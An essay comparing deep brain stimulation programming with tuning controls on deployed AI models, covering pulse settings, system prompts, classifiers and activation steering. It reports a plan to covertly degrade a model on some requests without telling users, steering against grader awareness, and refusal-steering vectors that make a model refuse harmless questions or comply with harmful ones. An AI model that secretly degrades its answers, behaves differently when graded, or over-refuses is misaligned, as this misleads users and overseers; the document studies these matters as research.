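# Deep Brain Stimulation Programming as a Precedent for Tuning Controls on Deployed AI Models

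## Deep brain stimulation and the controls on deployed AI models

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a device under the skin of the chest sends small electrical pulses through wires to electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Neurologists use it mostly for movement disorders. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* (Koeglsperger, Palleis et al., 2019) calls it the treatment of choice for advanced Parkinson's disease, essential tremor that drugs do not control, and severe dystonia, a condition in which muscles contract involuntarily. Some hospitals also offer it for psychiatric illness, chiefly obsessive-compulsive disorder.

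In the months after surgery, a clinician adjusts the pulses, watches the patient and adjusts again. Clinicians call this programming, although it involves no coding, and much of it is trial and error.

Companies that release AI models are in a comparable position. When a model's behaviour turns out to need correcting after release, the developer adjusts one of several controls without an agreed procedure. DBS teams have worked this way since the early 1990s, while AI developers have done so for only a few years. If the two kinds of adjustment are alike, experience with DBS should predict some of the problems AI developers have run into.

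### What a clinician can change after the operation

Each electrode, or lead, has several metal contacts near its tip, and the clinician can switch each one on individually. On older leads the contacts are rings, so the current spreads evenly in all directions. Newer leads divide two of the rings into three segments each, which lets the clinician steer the current towards one side.

In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small cluster of nerve cells. Each pulse sets up an electric field around the active contact, and the field excites nerve fibres within its reach. Researchers still argue about why this relieves symptoms. The side effects are easier to explain, because most come from current spreading into neighbouring tissue. The internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that carries commands to the muscles, runs beside the nucleus, and current that reaches it makes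 the face twitch or pull. Current that reaches a nearby tract for the sense of touch causes tingling. Parts of the nucleus itself serve emotion and thought, so a field that helps the limbs can also affect mood if it spreads too far.

The clinician shapes the field with four settings. The choice of contact decides where the current enters the tissue. Amplitude is the strength of each pulse, in volts or milliamps. Pulse width is its length, in microseconds (millionths of a second), and frequency is the number of pulses per second, in hertz. The energy that the device delivers each second depends on the last three:

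energy per second = V² × pulse width × frequency ÷ R

Here V is the amplitude in volts and R is the electrical resistance. Doubling the voltage therefore increases energy use as much as making every pulse four times as long.

In the studies that Koeglsperger and colleagues reviewed, changing the amplitude improved the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease more than energy-equivalent changes in pulse width or frequency. Stimulation at 50 and at 130 hertz improved tremor, stiffness and slowness, whereas 5 to 10 hertz left patients worse than no stimulation, and rates above 185 hertz brought no significant further gain. Pulse widths between 60 and 210 microseconds helped with tremor and stiffness, but patients generally tolerated longer pulses badly. A later trial with 15 patients found that pulses of 30 microseconds, half the customary length, worked no worse and left more room before side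 effects began.

The therapeutic window is the gap between the lowest stimulation amplitude that helps the patient and the lowest that causes harm. Each electrode contact has its own window, which shifts when the clinician changes the pulse width or frequency.

Adjustable settings matter partly because surgeons cannot put the lead exactly where they want it. With current techniques, they place it 1 to 2 millimetres from the target on average, and the brain can shift by 2 to 4 millimetres during the operation. Earlier studies reported placement errors in up to 40% of operations, though clinicians can often compensate by choosing another contact or reshaping the field. Once the lead is in, only the settings can be changed without more surgery.

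Clinicians cannot try every setting. Testing four ring contacts in steps of 0.1 milliamps up to 5 milliamps gives 200 settings on one side of the brain, at a single pulse width and frequency. Segmented leads increase the number further. Clinicians therefore rely largely on personal experience, and Koeglsperger and colleagues found few detailed algorithms beyond expert recommendations.

Symptoms also respond to stimulation at different speeds. Stiffness disappears within about 20 seconds of effective stimulation and returns within a minute of switching it off, so it is a convenient sign to test. Problems with posture and walking may take hours or days to improve, and some forms of dystonia take much longer. During an afternoon appointment, a clinician can see the fast responses but has to guess at the slow ones.

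### The controls on a released model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. As the model processes a text, each layer in turn produces temporary numbers called activations, and the last layer produces the next piece of text. A developer can intervene at several of these points after release. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these interventions by picturing behaviour as movement through a landscape. Further training reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

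The system prompt is the quickest of the product controls. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages and can rewrite without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that pre-release tests found some regressions in how the new model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, as well as weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic largely addressed these problems by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai service, and left the more lasting repair to the training of future models.

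Default settings are another control. The most prominent is reasoning effort, which governs how much work a model does on a problem before it answers. The highest value is not always the best. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 performed best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, but corrected this to "high" two days after the release.

Another control is the classifier, an automatic filter that scores a request or an answer and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ mainly in the set of classifiers around Fable 5. These react to topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers), and to work on frontier AI development. When one fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.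 Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of attacking software, while Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

Classifiers are also the control that developers most openly describe as something to adjust after launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He hoped the company could tune them over time. A DBS clinician might likewise expect to adjust the settings from a first programming session.

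Post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run, changes the weights, so its effects are persistent and usually broad. Anthropic gave the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model substantial post-training before release, and developers can repeat the process for later versions. Ostermann and colleagues describe full retraining of the weights as reliable on the target task but expensive, hard to reverse, and prone to causing unintended changes in other behaviour. A prompt is easy to undo but sensitive to wording.

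Activation steering leaves the weights and the prompt alone and adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. To find the direction, researchers often run the model on contrasting prompts, "Love" against "Hate" for instance, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The intervention itself is a single addition:

x′ = x + αv

where x stands for the activations at some layer, v for the direction, and α for the steering strength, a number that somebody has to choose. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, applied the method to an open model that mostly responded to tasks by asking the user for help. With a direction for "autonomy" added, the model ran code and searched the web on its own instead.

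Of all these controls, steering looks most like brain stimulation. It adds a signal to a running system at a chosen place and strength, and the intervention ends when the signal is removed. The layer corresponds roughly to the contact and α to the amplitude, while pulse width and frequency have no obvious counterpart. The side effects are also similar in kind, because a model's internal signals overlap and a direction meant for one behaviour can disturb another. Ostermann and colleagues report that current practice relies on custom implementations and manual tuning to choose the strength. Similarly, the DBS review found seven years earlier that programming relied on personal experience.

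### Whether released models use steering

System prompts, effort settings, classifiers and post-training are in ordinary commercial use. Steering is harder to classify, because for about a day in June 2026 it appeared to be too.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced a paragraph from the original system card about requests to help build frontier AI models. Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The last is a form of training that saves computing power by adjusting only a small part of a model. Anthropic would not notify users. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

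Researchers objected within hours, mainly to the secrecy. Goldman reported the next day that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguards visible. By 11 June the company had revised the card, and these requests, too, now fell back openly to an Opus model.

This is the clearest case of a laboratory announcing steering as part of a general release, though a weak one. The original wording listed steering as one of several methods, so it does not establish that a steering vector was ever applied to a customer's request. The purpose was also unusual, because Anthropic meant to make the model less useful to a few people rather than tune its behaviour for everyone.

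Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the versions that followed in September, describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers placed on top. GovAI's August 2026 survey of developers' practice, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, does not include steering among its five safeguards, which are training data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

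Goedecke, a software engineer writing before the Fable 5 release, argued that a laboratory that wants different behaviour can train the model instead of steering it, and that customers who reach a model over the internet cannot steer it because they have no access to its activations. Laboratories do use steering to study models. In tests before release, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against "grader awareness", internal signs that the model's work was being graded, to see what changed. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic research programme, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons can steer open-weight models about as well as directions that researchers obtain by training.

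As of September 2026, the public record supports treating steering as a research tool, but it cannot rule out undisclosed use in deployed models. Outsiders learned of the June measure because Anthropic disclosed it, and users cannot easily notice a small change to a model's activations.

### Where the comparison comes from

Steering research already uses medical language. Yap plots "dose-response" curves for steering strength and writes of a "therapeutic window" between a strength that does little and one at which the output collapses. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how many layers to steer for each input, warns of damaged fluency "at high dose". These terms come from pharmacology, and DBS clinicians borrowed them from there too. Koeglsperger and colleagues explain the therapeutic window by likening stimulation to a drug.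 The shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the two fields face the same problem, since both may only have found the same metaphor useful.

Health researchers have compared AI with medicines more deliberately. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Hanover with 29 invited researchers. Participants wanted AI systems in healthcare to go through stages like those of drug development, in which a compound starts in the laboratory, goes through phased testing for safety and effectiveness, and is monitored once it is on the market. These are the opinions of a small group of specialists, with no patients among them, and they concern medical tools more than general chatbots. The demand is still reasonable, and participants observed that clinical validation and monitoring studies of medical AI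 remain limited.

The same work shows a limit of the analogy. Bürger and colleagues warn that the performance and safety of a medical AI system can change over time and between settings and populations, so a single evaluation before launch is not enough. Regulators also monitor drugs after approval, because new kinds of patients take them, but the drugs themselves stay the same. A developer can rewrite an AI system's system prompt overnight or replace its weights in the next version, and the earlier test results then describe a system that has since changed.

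DBS seems closer to AI on this point. The implant stays in place while its settings keep changing, and a patient may go home with a combination of settings that no trial ever tested. DBS is further from AI in another respect, since a clinician adjusts one device for one person, while a chatbot developer often adjusts one system for millions.

No established literature treats DBS itself as a precedent for controls on AI models. The sources on each side describe their own field, and the link between them is an inference, which can fail. It is worth stating in a form that evidence could contradict. If tuning a deployed model is like programming a stimulator, then:

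1. Starting values will rest on convention more than on measurement.
2. The usable range of a control will differ from model to model and from context to context.
3. One setting will not suit all users.
4. Settings that developers choose on quick signs will miss slow harms.
5. Changes that overlap in time will hide the cause of a harm.
6. Automation will move the calibration problem to the signal that the automatic controller reads.

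## Choosing the starting setting

Although DBS programming relies heavily on trial and error, clinicians mostly start the same way with each Parkinson's patient. They switch on a single contact, set the frequency to 130 hertz and the pulse width to 60 microseconds, and raise the amplitude from a low value while watching the patient. No formal guideline requires this, and there is less evidence for the two fixed values than their popularity suggests.

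### The usual numbers in Parkinson's disease

Moscovich, de Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamentals of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in clinical practice*, found no universal guideline for managing stimulation after the operation, despite decades of experience. Most expert centres follow a standard routine, but the routines often differ between hospitals. The centres largely agree on frequency and pulse width. The reviewers note that 130 hertz and 60 microseconds work for most patients, although no evidence-based guideline defines either value.

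Clinicians usually start with one contact as the negative pole and the metal case of the device in the chest as the positive pole. This gives a roughly spherical field around the contact. Using a second contact on the same lead as the positive pole narrows the field, which helps when current spreads into tissue where it causes side effects.

*Chinese expert consensus on programming deep brain stimulation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed recommendation. Its panel of neurologists and neurosurgeons advises the clinician to first measure the electrical resistance at each contact to find hardware faults, and to begin with the side of the body that has the worse symptoms. The patient usually comes to the first session off Parkinson's medication, so that the drugs do not mask the effect of the current. The clinician then tries the contacts one by one with 60-microsecond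 pulses at 130 hertz, raising the amplitude by 0.2 to 0.5 volts at a time.

The panel also covers what to do when the first settings don't work. On a device without a rechargeable battery, the voltage should generally stay at or below 3.6 volts. A clinician who reaches that limit can lengthen the pulse to 90 microseconds and lower the voltage. Patients who freeze while walking may do better at 60 hertz. Chen and colleagues based this advice on published studies and their own experience. They describe the common values as starting points because patients vary too much to receive the same settings, and they expect clinicians to need four or five sessions over three to six months.

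Clinicians agree less about what counts as a low amplitude. The team in the 2025 study *Image-guided optimization of current steering in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease* started at 0.5 milliamps and raised the current gradually. *Developing a Deep Brain Stimulation Neuromodulation Network*, a 2016 report from another centre, describes clinicians who mapped every contact first and then chose a moderate 2 to 2.5 volts. At a resistance of 1,000 ohms, that is 2 to 2.5 milliamps, at least four times the 2025 team's starting current. Both teams used 130 hertz.

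### Where 60 microseconds came from

The standard pulse width of 60 microseconds is partly a result of old hardware limits. Early stimulators could only produce pulses between 60 and 450 microseconds, according to the 2022 review *Past, Present, and Future of Deep Brain Stimulation*, while newer ones can go down to 10. Clinicians who wanted the shortest available pulse chose 60, and it stayed in use after stimulators could produce shorter ones.

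Researchers could then test whether a shorter pulse was better, as in CUSTOM-DBS, the 15-patient trial mentioned earlier, where 30-microsecond pulses left more room before side effects. *Pulse duration settings in subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2017) reports that the comparison was double-blind, with patients off their medication, and that movement scores were non-inferior, meaning any loss of benefit stayed within a margin the researchers accepted as unimportant.

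An earlier experiment by Reich and colleagues, which Koeglsperger and colleagues summarise, is consistent with this. Compared with pulses of 60 microseconds, the therapeutic window widened by an average of 182% at 30 microseconds and shrank by 46% at 120. The proposed explanation is fibre thickness, since short pulses seem to act mainly on the nerve fibres whose stimulation relieves symptoms, and less on the thick fibres of the neighbouring motor pathways.

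A shorter pulse needs a stronger current. In Reich's experiment, the amplitude that controlled stiffness rose from a mean of 1.6 milliamps at 60 microseconds to 2.9 milliamps at 30. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that the energy required fell nevertheless, and the CUSTOM-DBS researchers also call the shorter pulse more energy efficient. The mean amplitudes point the other way. The charge in each pulse is current times duration, which falls by about 9%, from 96 to 87 nanocoulombs. Energy grows with the square of the current, so at the same frequency and resistance it rises by about 64%:

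(2.9² × 30) ÷ (1.6² × 60) ≈ 1.64

Averages across patients can hide savings in individuals, but the claim about battery life looks weaker than the claim about side effects. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Schedlich-Teufer, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) also describes the energy saving as controversial.

A trial of 15 people shows that clinicians settled on 60 microseconds before anyone had properly compared it with the shorter pulses that later became possible. A trial of that size is not enough by itself to change worldwide practice.

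### How far settings move in a year

Schedlich-Teufer and colleagues examined how long patients stay on the standard values, using the records of 145 people with Parkinson's disease at University Hospital Cologne, all with electrodes in both subthalamic nuclei. Clinicians switched the device on five to seven days after surgery at 130 hertz and 60 microseconds, using the contact level that had worked best during the operation. Doctors at a rehabilitation centre then raised the amplitude and adjusted the medication over several weeks. The hospital tested the contacts again at three months.

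The researchers counted a setting as basic if it used one contact level, with current spreading evenly in all directions, at 60 microseconds and 130 hertz. At three months, 40.7% of patients had left the basic setting, rising to 55.9% at six months and 73.8% at twelve. The basic setting therefore seems to suit only about a quarter of patients for a full year.

Most of the changes, however, were to where the current went. A year after surgery, 42.1% of patients had current directed towards one side of the lead and 31.7% had it spread over several levels. Only 23.4% had a pulse width other than 60 microseconds, nearly always a shorter one, and 26.8% had a frequency other than 130 hertz, mostly a higher one. Both values had changed in eight patients, so by the study's counts 80 of the 145, or 55%, still had exactly 60 microseconds and 130 hertz.

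That figure may mean that the values were good enough to give clinicians little reason to change them, or that clinicians adjust the settings they think of as adjustable and leave the defaults alone. The records don't show which explanation is right, because the hospital did not systematically document why clinicians changed a setting. Changes in pulse width did not become significantly more common over the year, even though every device in the study allowed them and the Cologne group had run short-pulse trials itself.

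Starting everyone on the same values may also have delayed progress for some patients. At three months, patients who would later leave the basic setting had cut their Parkinson's medication by 44%, compared with 56% for those who stayed on it throughout and 58% for those who had already left it. By twelve months the differences were no longer significant. The study was retrospective and covered a single specialist centre, so it cannot establish that changing the setting closed the gap.

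### When to switch the device on

Clinicians agree much less about when to turn the device on than about which settings to start with. Moscovich and colleagues report that some centres turn it on one day after surgery, while others wait up to two months.

Clinicians wait because the operation itself relieves symptoms for a while. Pushing an electrode into the subthalamic nucleus damages a small amount of tissue, and the injury and the swelling around it improve movement even when the device is off. This microlesion effect makes an early session hard to interpret, because the patient has fewer symptoms left for the current to improve. The electrical resistance of the tissue also fluctuates as it heals, so a fixed voltage delivers a changing current.

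Patients can improve considerably before stimulation begins. The 2017 review *DBS Programming* describes a randomised trial in which one group had the electrodes implanted but waited for stimulation. Three months after surgery, nearly 40% of that group had gained more than two hours a day of "on" time, the hours in which medication works well. The reviewers attribute the gain to the implantation, although patients' expectations after brain surgery could account for part of it.

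Researchers disagree about how long the microlesion effect lasts. In the 2012 brain-imaging study *The Subthalamic Microlesion Story in Parkinson's Disease*, it disappeared within one month, so the study recommended delaying stimulation by at least a few weeks. In a later trial, *One Pass Thalamic and Subthalamic Stimulation*, the stimulator was left off for a month for the same reason. A 2024 study, *Cognitive aspects of motor control deteriorate while off treatment*, describes a decline over the months after surgery. The longest estimate comes from a 2019 analysis of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, *The effects of deep-brain non-stimulation in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder*, which cites Parkinson's studies that still detected the effect after 6 or even 12 months. If that is right, waiting four weeks removes only part of the problem, and symptoms that return in the following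 months could look like a poor choice of setting.

Starting early has advantages too, since the patient gets treatment sooner and avoids an extra trip to the hospital. Chen and colleagues called the timing controversial in 2018, when most Chinese hospitals began two to four weeks after surgery.

The survey by Pal, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson's disease in India*, gives recent figures for one country. The researchers approached 54 clinicians who programme DBS, and 50 answered, from 37 centres in 18 cities. They reported starting stimulation at these times after surgeons implanted the pulse generator, the device in the chest:

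| Start of stimulation | Clinicians (of 50) |
|---|---|
| 1–2 weeks | 25 |
| 3–4 weeks | 14 |
| 1–3 months | 3 |
| More than 3 months | 1 |
| Other | 7 |

Some hospitals implant the generator in a separate operation after the electrodes, so these intervals may not match those counted from brain surgery.

The clinicians also differed in how they ran the first session. Thirty preferred to start with current spreading evenly around the lead, six preferred segments that direct it to one side, and fourteen decided according to the patient. When asked about their usual strategy, with more than one answer allowed, 35 chose a combination of testing each contact in turn and recording brain signals through the lead, and 22 chose contact testing alone. But when they ranked the strategies by how often they used them, 56% put traditional contact testing in the top category and only 34% put the combination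 there. Their answers evidently depended on how the question was worded. The survey also over-represents experienced programmers and southern India, where 70% of the respondents worked.

Time limits what any of them can do. For a patient with electrodes on both sides, 21 of the 50 set aside 30 to 60 minutes and 19 set aside 61 to 90. Only four allowed more than two hours. Testing 200 amplitude settings on each side, with 20 seconds for stiffness to respond to each, would take 2 hours and 13 minutes. According to the 2025 review *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, clinicians usually raise the amplitude in steps of 0.5 milliamps or volts. This cuts the search to about 27 minutes. Keeping pulse width and frequency fixed saves far more time, because the clinician would have to repeat the search for each additional value. This is a good practical reason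 to have a convention, even if nobody has shown that it is optimal.

Follow-up practice also varies. *Global Variability in Deep Brain Stimulation Practices for Parkinson's Disease* (Mahajan, Butala and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of centres in 59 countries, conducted in 2015 and 2016. Of the respondents, 43% had a fixed schedule of follow-up visits and 12% had no specific routine. Only a fifth of those invited took part.

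### Starting without a signal in psychiatric treatment

The Parkinson's convention depends on symptoms that respond while the patient is still in the room, which psychiatric symptoms rarely do. Beydler, Katzell and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, state that psychiatrists have no definitive algorithm for programming after the operation. Some look for a sudden smile, laughter or lift in mood when they switch on a contact, because such a reaction might indicate a good location. About two-thirds of contacts produce no noticeable effect on mood or the body, and nobody yet knows how well a smile predicts recovery.

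The few stimulation settings that psychiatrists have in common seem to come from movement disorders. Naesström, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of electric field in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, followed eleven patients whose stimulation began an average of 12 days after surgery (range 3 to 30). The team tested each contact at the first session, mainly for side effects, then raised the voltage over several months to try to reduce obsessions, compulsions and anxiety. A year later all eleven were at 130 hertz, as most Parkinson's patients are, but their pulse widths ranged from 60 to 150 microseconds, and only four were at 60.

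The results gave little guidance about which pulse width to choose in future. At 12 months, patients who had responded to treatment had shorter pulses on average than those who had not (81 against 98 microseconds). At 24 months, responders had longer pulses (105 against 78 microseconds). With eleven patients, both differences could be due to chance.

The claim that DBS has no consensus on starting settings is about right for obsessive-compulsive disorder but too strong for Parkinson's disease, mainly because feedback comes faster in Parkinson's. A clinician who can feel a patient's stiffness disappear within seconds can start with any reasonable pulse width and frequency and correct the amplitude immediately, while a psychiatrist who starts with the wrong electrode contact may need months to find out.

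### Steering strengths without a common unit

If a neurologist reports stimulation settings of 2 milliamps, 60 microseconds and 130 hertz, a colleague elsewhere can set another stimulator to the same values. Researchers who steer language models cannot yet share settings this way, because a steering strength of 3 may be a very different intervention in one paper than in another.

Steering moves the model's activations by a distance equal to the strength α multiplied by the length of the vector v. Some researchers use v without rescaling it, so α = 1 adds the raw vector. Others first divide v by its length, so α equals the distance. The typical size of activations also differs between layers, so the same distance can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another.

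Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, give enough detail to work out a conversion. They studied refusal in Tülu-3-8B, a small open model. For each of several datasets, they built a steering vector by contrasting requests paired with refusals and requests paired with compliant answers. Adding the vector made the model more likely to refuse, and at a high enough strength the model refused even harmless questions, such as what an execution is. They then looked for the lowest strength at which the model refused each question.

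They divided every vector by its length but expressed the strengths on what they call a nominal scale, which they had fixed at an earlier layer, block 13. The final experiments took place at block 16, where activations are larger by a factor of 1.360. The distance actually added was therefore

3 × 1.360 = 4.08

at a nominal strength of 3. Two of their vectors show what this means for someone who uses raw vectors instead. The vector from a dataset called WildJailbreak had a length of 5.896, and the one from a dataset called Do-Not-Answer had a length of 2.829.

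| | WildJailbreak vector | Do-Not-Answer vector |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the raw vector | 5.896 | 2.829 |
| Distance added at nominal strength 3 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| The same distance as a multiple of the raw vector | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Distance added if α = 1 with the raw vector | 5.90 | 2.83 |

For both vectors, the model first refused harmless questions that merely look harmful at a median nominal strength of 3. In raw units, the WildJailbreak vector seems to need half as much steering as the Do-Not-Answer vector, a difference Bodin and colleagues attribute to vector length alone. A developer who simply set α to 1 would overshoot the median by about 45% with the WildJailbreak vector and fall about 31% short of it with the Do-Not-Answer vector.

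The nominal scale can also be misleading. A reader who saw "3" in the paper and added three units at block 16 would apply only about three-quarters of the intended amount. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is built on the same base as Tülu and where the factor between the two layers was 1.140. In both models, a vector from the pooled data needed a median nominal strength of 5 to produce compliance with harmful requests on the HarmBench test. That strength corresponds to a distance of 6.8 in Tülu and 5.7 in Llama.

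DBS has a milder version of this problem. Older stimulators hold the voltage constant, and newer ones can hold the current constant. A setting of 3 volts delivers 3 milliamps at a resistance of 1,000 ohms and 4 milliamps at 750. Clinicians can convert between the two because the device measures the resistance. To compare patients on different settings, Schedlich-Teufer and colleagues multiplied amplitude, pulse width and frequency to get the charge delivered per second. A setting of 2 milliamps, 60 microseconds and 130 hertz delivers 15.6 microcoulombs per second on any device.

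Steering researchers could similarly report the distance added as a fraction of the typical length of activations at that layer. Bodin and colleagues already use activation size to convert between layers. This unit still would not make settings transferable from one vector to another. The two vectors above first worked at the same median strength, but the WildJailbreak vector changed the response at some strength for an average of 96% of test prompts, and the Do-Not-Answer vector for only 73%. A strength is of little use without the direction it belongs to, just as an amplitude is of little use to a clinician who does not know which contact it applies to.

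Steering has no standard starting values like the 130 hertz and 60 microseconds used in deep brain stimulation, which counts against the prediction that starting values will rest on convention. Bodin and colleagues tried several layers and chose the earliest at which some strength could change every response in both models. They then tested strengths in small steps up to a nominal 12 for harmful requests and 8 for harmless ones, with 100 prompts in each of five test sets. Researchers can run this search because a model can answer the same questions at every setting without tiring. No patient could sit through an equivalent search, so clinicians have to rely on habit. However, researchers have to repeat the measurement for each new model, layer and vector, and other teams can reuse little of the result because there is no common unit.

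### Prompts, defaults and standards

System prompts and default settings are harder to assess because developers say little publicly about how they choose the first version. Two episodes from Anthropic's release of Fable 5, the system prompt update and the corrected effort level, suggest that Anthropic combined testing with quick correction. They do not establish a general method or show how many alternatives Anthropic compared.

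DBS clinicians can start low and increase slowly because amplitude runs from weak to strong. The possible wordings of a prompt also lack such a scale. A developer can add a sentence to an instruction or make it firmer, but cannot be sure that the new version will have a slightly larger effect than the last. Effort levels, unlike prompt wordings, do at least have an order.

None of the three main general frameworks for AI risk contains a procedure for choosing a first steering strength, system prompt or effort level. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary guidance on how organisations should identify, measure and manage risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer, since it requires providers of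 high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. It lets providers choose those thresholds, as long as they are appropriate for the system's purpose. More specialised technical standards may include a procedure for choosing starting settings, particularly those that European standards bodies have been drafting to support the Act.

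## Finding the range between too weak and too strong

With pulse width and frequency fixed by convention, a DBS clinician must still find which contact to use and how much current to send through it. The usual method is monopolar review. The clinician tests one contact at a time, raises the amplitude until the patient improves, keeps raising it until a side effect appears, and records both values. Researchers who steer language models use a similar procedure. They raise the steering strength step by step, score both the intended behaviour and the quality of the text, and look for a strength that produces the behaviour without badly degrading the text.

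### Testing one contact at a time

The clinician needs a symptom that reacts quickly and doesn't depend on the patient's effort. In Parkinson's disease this is usually stiffness at the wrist. The patient relaxes the arm while the clinician bends and straightens the hand and feels how strongly the muscles resist. Effective stimulation reduces muscle tone by about 70% within 20 to 30 seconds, according to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*. Slowness of movement responds later and varies with tiredness and expectation, and tremor can come and go on its own. Because stiffness takes up to a minute to return, a clinician who moves on too soon may credit the next contact with relief left over from the last one.

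Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest choosing two or three tests that suit the patient's symptoms, such as finger tapping or timed walking, and repeating them throughout. They advise against judging by stiffness alone.

For each contact, the clinician raises the amplitude in steps of 0.1 to 0.5 milliamps. The lowest amplitude that eases the stiffness is the benefit threshold. The clinician continues until a side effect appears, which gives the side-effect threshold, or until the amplitude reaches 5 milliamps. On leads with divided rings, the clinician first tests each ring with all its segments on, then tests the single segments of the best ring. The clinician chooses the contact with the lowest benefit threshold and the widest therapeutic window. Some centres run the test with an external stimulator before they implant the generator, so the surgeon can still adjust the depth of the lead.

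Clinicians generally send the patient home with the amplitude set below the top of the therapeutic window. They usually begin with 1 to 2 volts and raise the amplitude at later visits. Most systems also let patients adjust the amplitude themselves, within limits the clinician sets.

Setting the side-effect threshold takes some judgement, because unwanted effects are not all equally important to avoid. Tingling usually fades within hours, whereas muscle contractions persist until the clinician lowers the amplitude. Dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that also occur with Parkinson's medication, often starts only a few hours after the session. The contact that provokes it during early programming is usually the one that relieves symptoms best, so a clinician who rejected every contact with an unwanted effect would lose some of the best ones. Some mood changes take weeks to develop, so they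 do not appear during the session.

### How wide the window is

In one study that Koeglsperger and colleagues reviewed, the current that relieved wrist stiffness ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 milliamps, and the current that caused side effects ranged from 1.3 to 3.4 milliamps. These ranges overlap between 1.3 and 1.7, so a current of 1.5 milliamps would be too weak for some patients and cause side effects in others, even if every patient had a range of currents that relieved stiffness without causing side effects.

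The overlap comes largely from small differences in where each lead ends up, since the distance to the internal capsule affects the stimulation level at which the face begins to pull. A contact near the capsule can relieve stiffness well and still be a poor choice. The benefit threshold also varies with the part of the lead used. The same review describes work by Pollo and colleagues, who stimulated through single segments during surgery and saw effects in some patients at only 0.3 milliamps. The reviewers concluded that the steps in current may have to be much smaller than 0.5 milliamps.

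The invented example below shows how a clinician compares contacts and why step size matters. Its thresholds lie within the measured ranges.

| | Contact A | Contact B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit begins | 1.1 mA | 1.6 mA |
| Side effects begin | 1.4 mA | 2.9 mA |
| Width of the window | 0.3 mA | 1.3 mA |
| Recorded in steps of 0.5 mA: benefit | 1.5 mA | 2.0 mA |
| Recorded in steps of 0.5 mA: side effects | 1.5 mA | 3.0 mA |

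Contact A needs less current, but contact B is the better choice because its window is more than four times as wide. With steps of 0.5 milliamps, contact A seems to have no window, because nothing happens at 1.0 milliamp, and at 1.5 the stiffness eases and the face pulls at the same time. Large steps make the search much shorter, but they can hide a narrow window.

Contact B has a cost, because it uses more of the battery. At its benefit threshold (1.6 volts, if the resistance is 1,000 ohms), the energy formula gives

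1.6² × 0.00006 × 130 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 20 microjoules per second

compared with about 9 for contact A at 1.1 volts. At double the voltage, 3.2 volts, contact B would use four times as much, about 80 microjoules per second, and the patient would by then have side effects.

Energy is useful for estimating battery life but is a poor measure of dose, because two settings can deliver the same energy and have quite different effects on the patient. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that frequencies below 50 hertz did not improve movement symptoms even when the total energy was similar.

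### Raising the steering strength step by step

The steering procedure closest to monopolar review comes from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), which studies whether models act on internal states that resemble good or bad feelings. Berg and Kaiser built a steering direction from the difference between a model's activations on passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and on passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. Before the main experiments, they had to decide how strongly to apply it in each of seven open models.

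At each candidate strength, they steered the model in the positive and negative directions while it wrote a batch of short texts, then applied two tests. The coherence test was a simple program that flagged texts with fewer than four words, heavy repetition or very few distinct words, and at least 75% of the texts had to pass. For the effect test, they fed the texts back through the model without steering and checked whether the content had shifted in the intended direction by a statistically detectable amount. They kept the highest strength that passed both tests in both directions.

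Each dose was a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations. The chosen fraction was 0.15 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.30 for an OLMo model and three Qwen models, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 for Mistral-Small-24B. The strongest usable dose thus differed more than fourfold between models, as expected from the comparison with DBS.

A clinician starts low in the window, while Berg and Kaiser took its upper edge. The upper edge is reasonable for an experiment that needs a clear effect, but it would leave little margin in a product, especially since the coherence test allows up to a quarter of the texts to fail.

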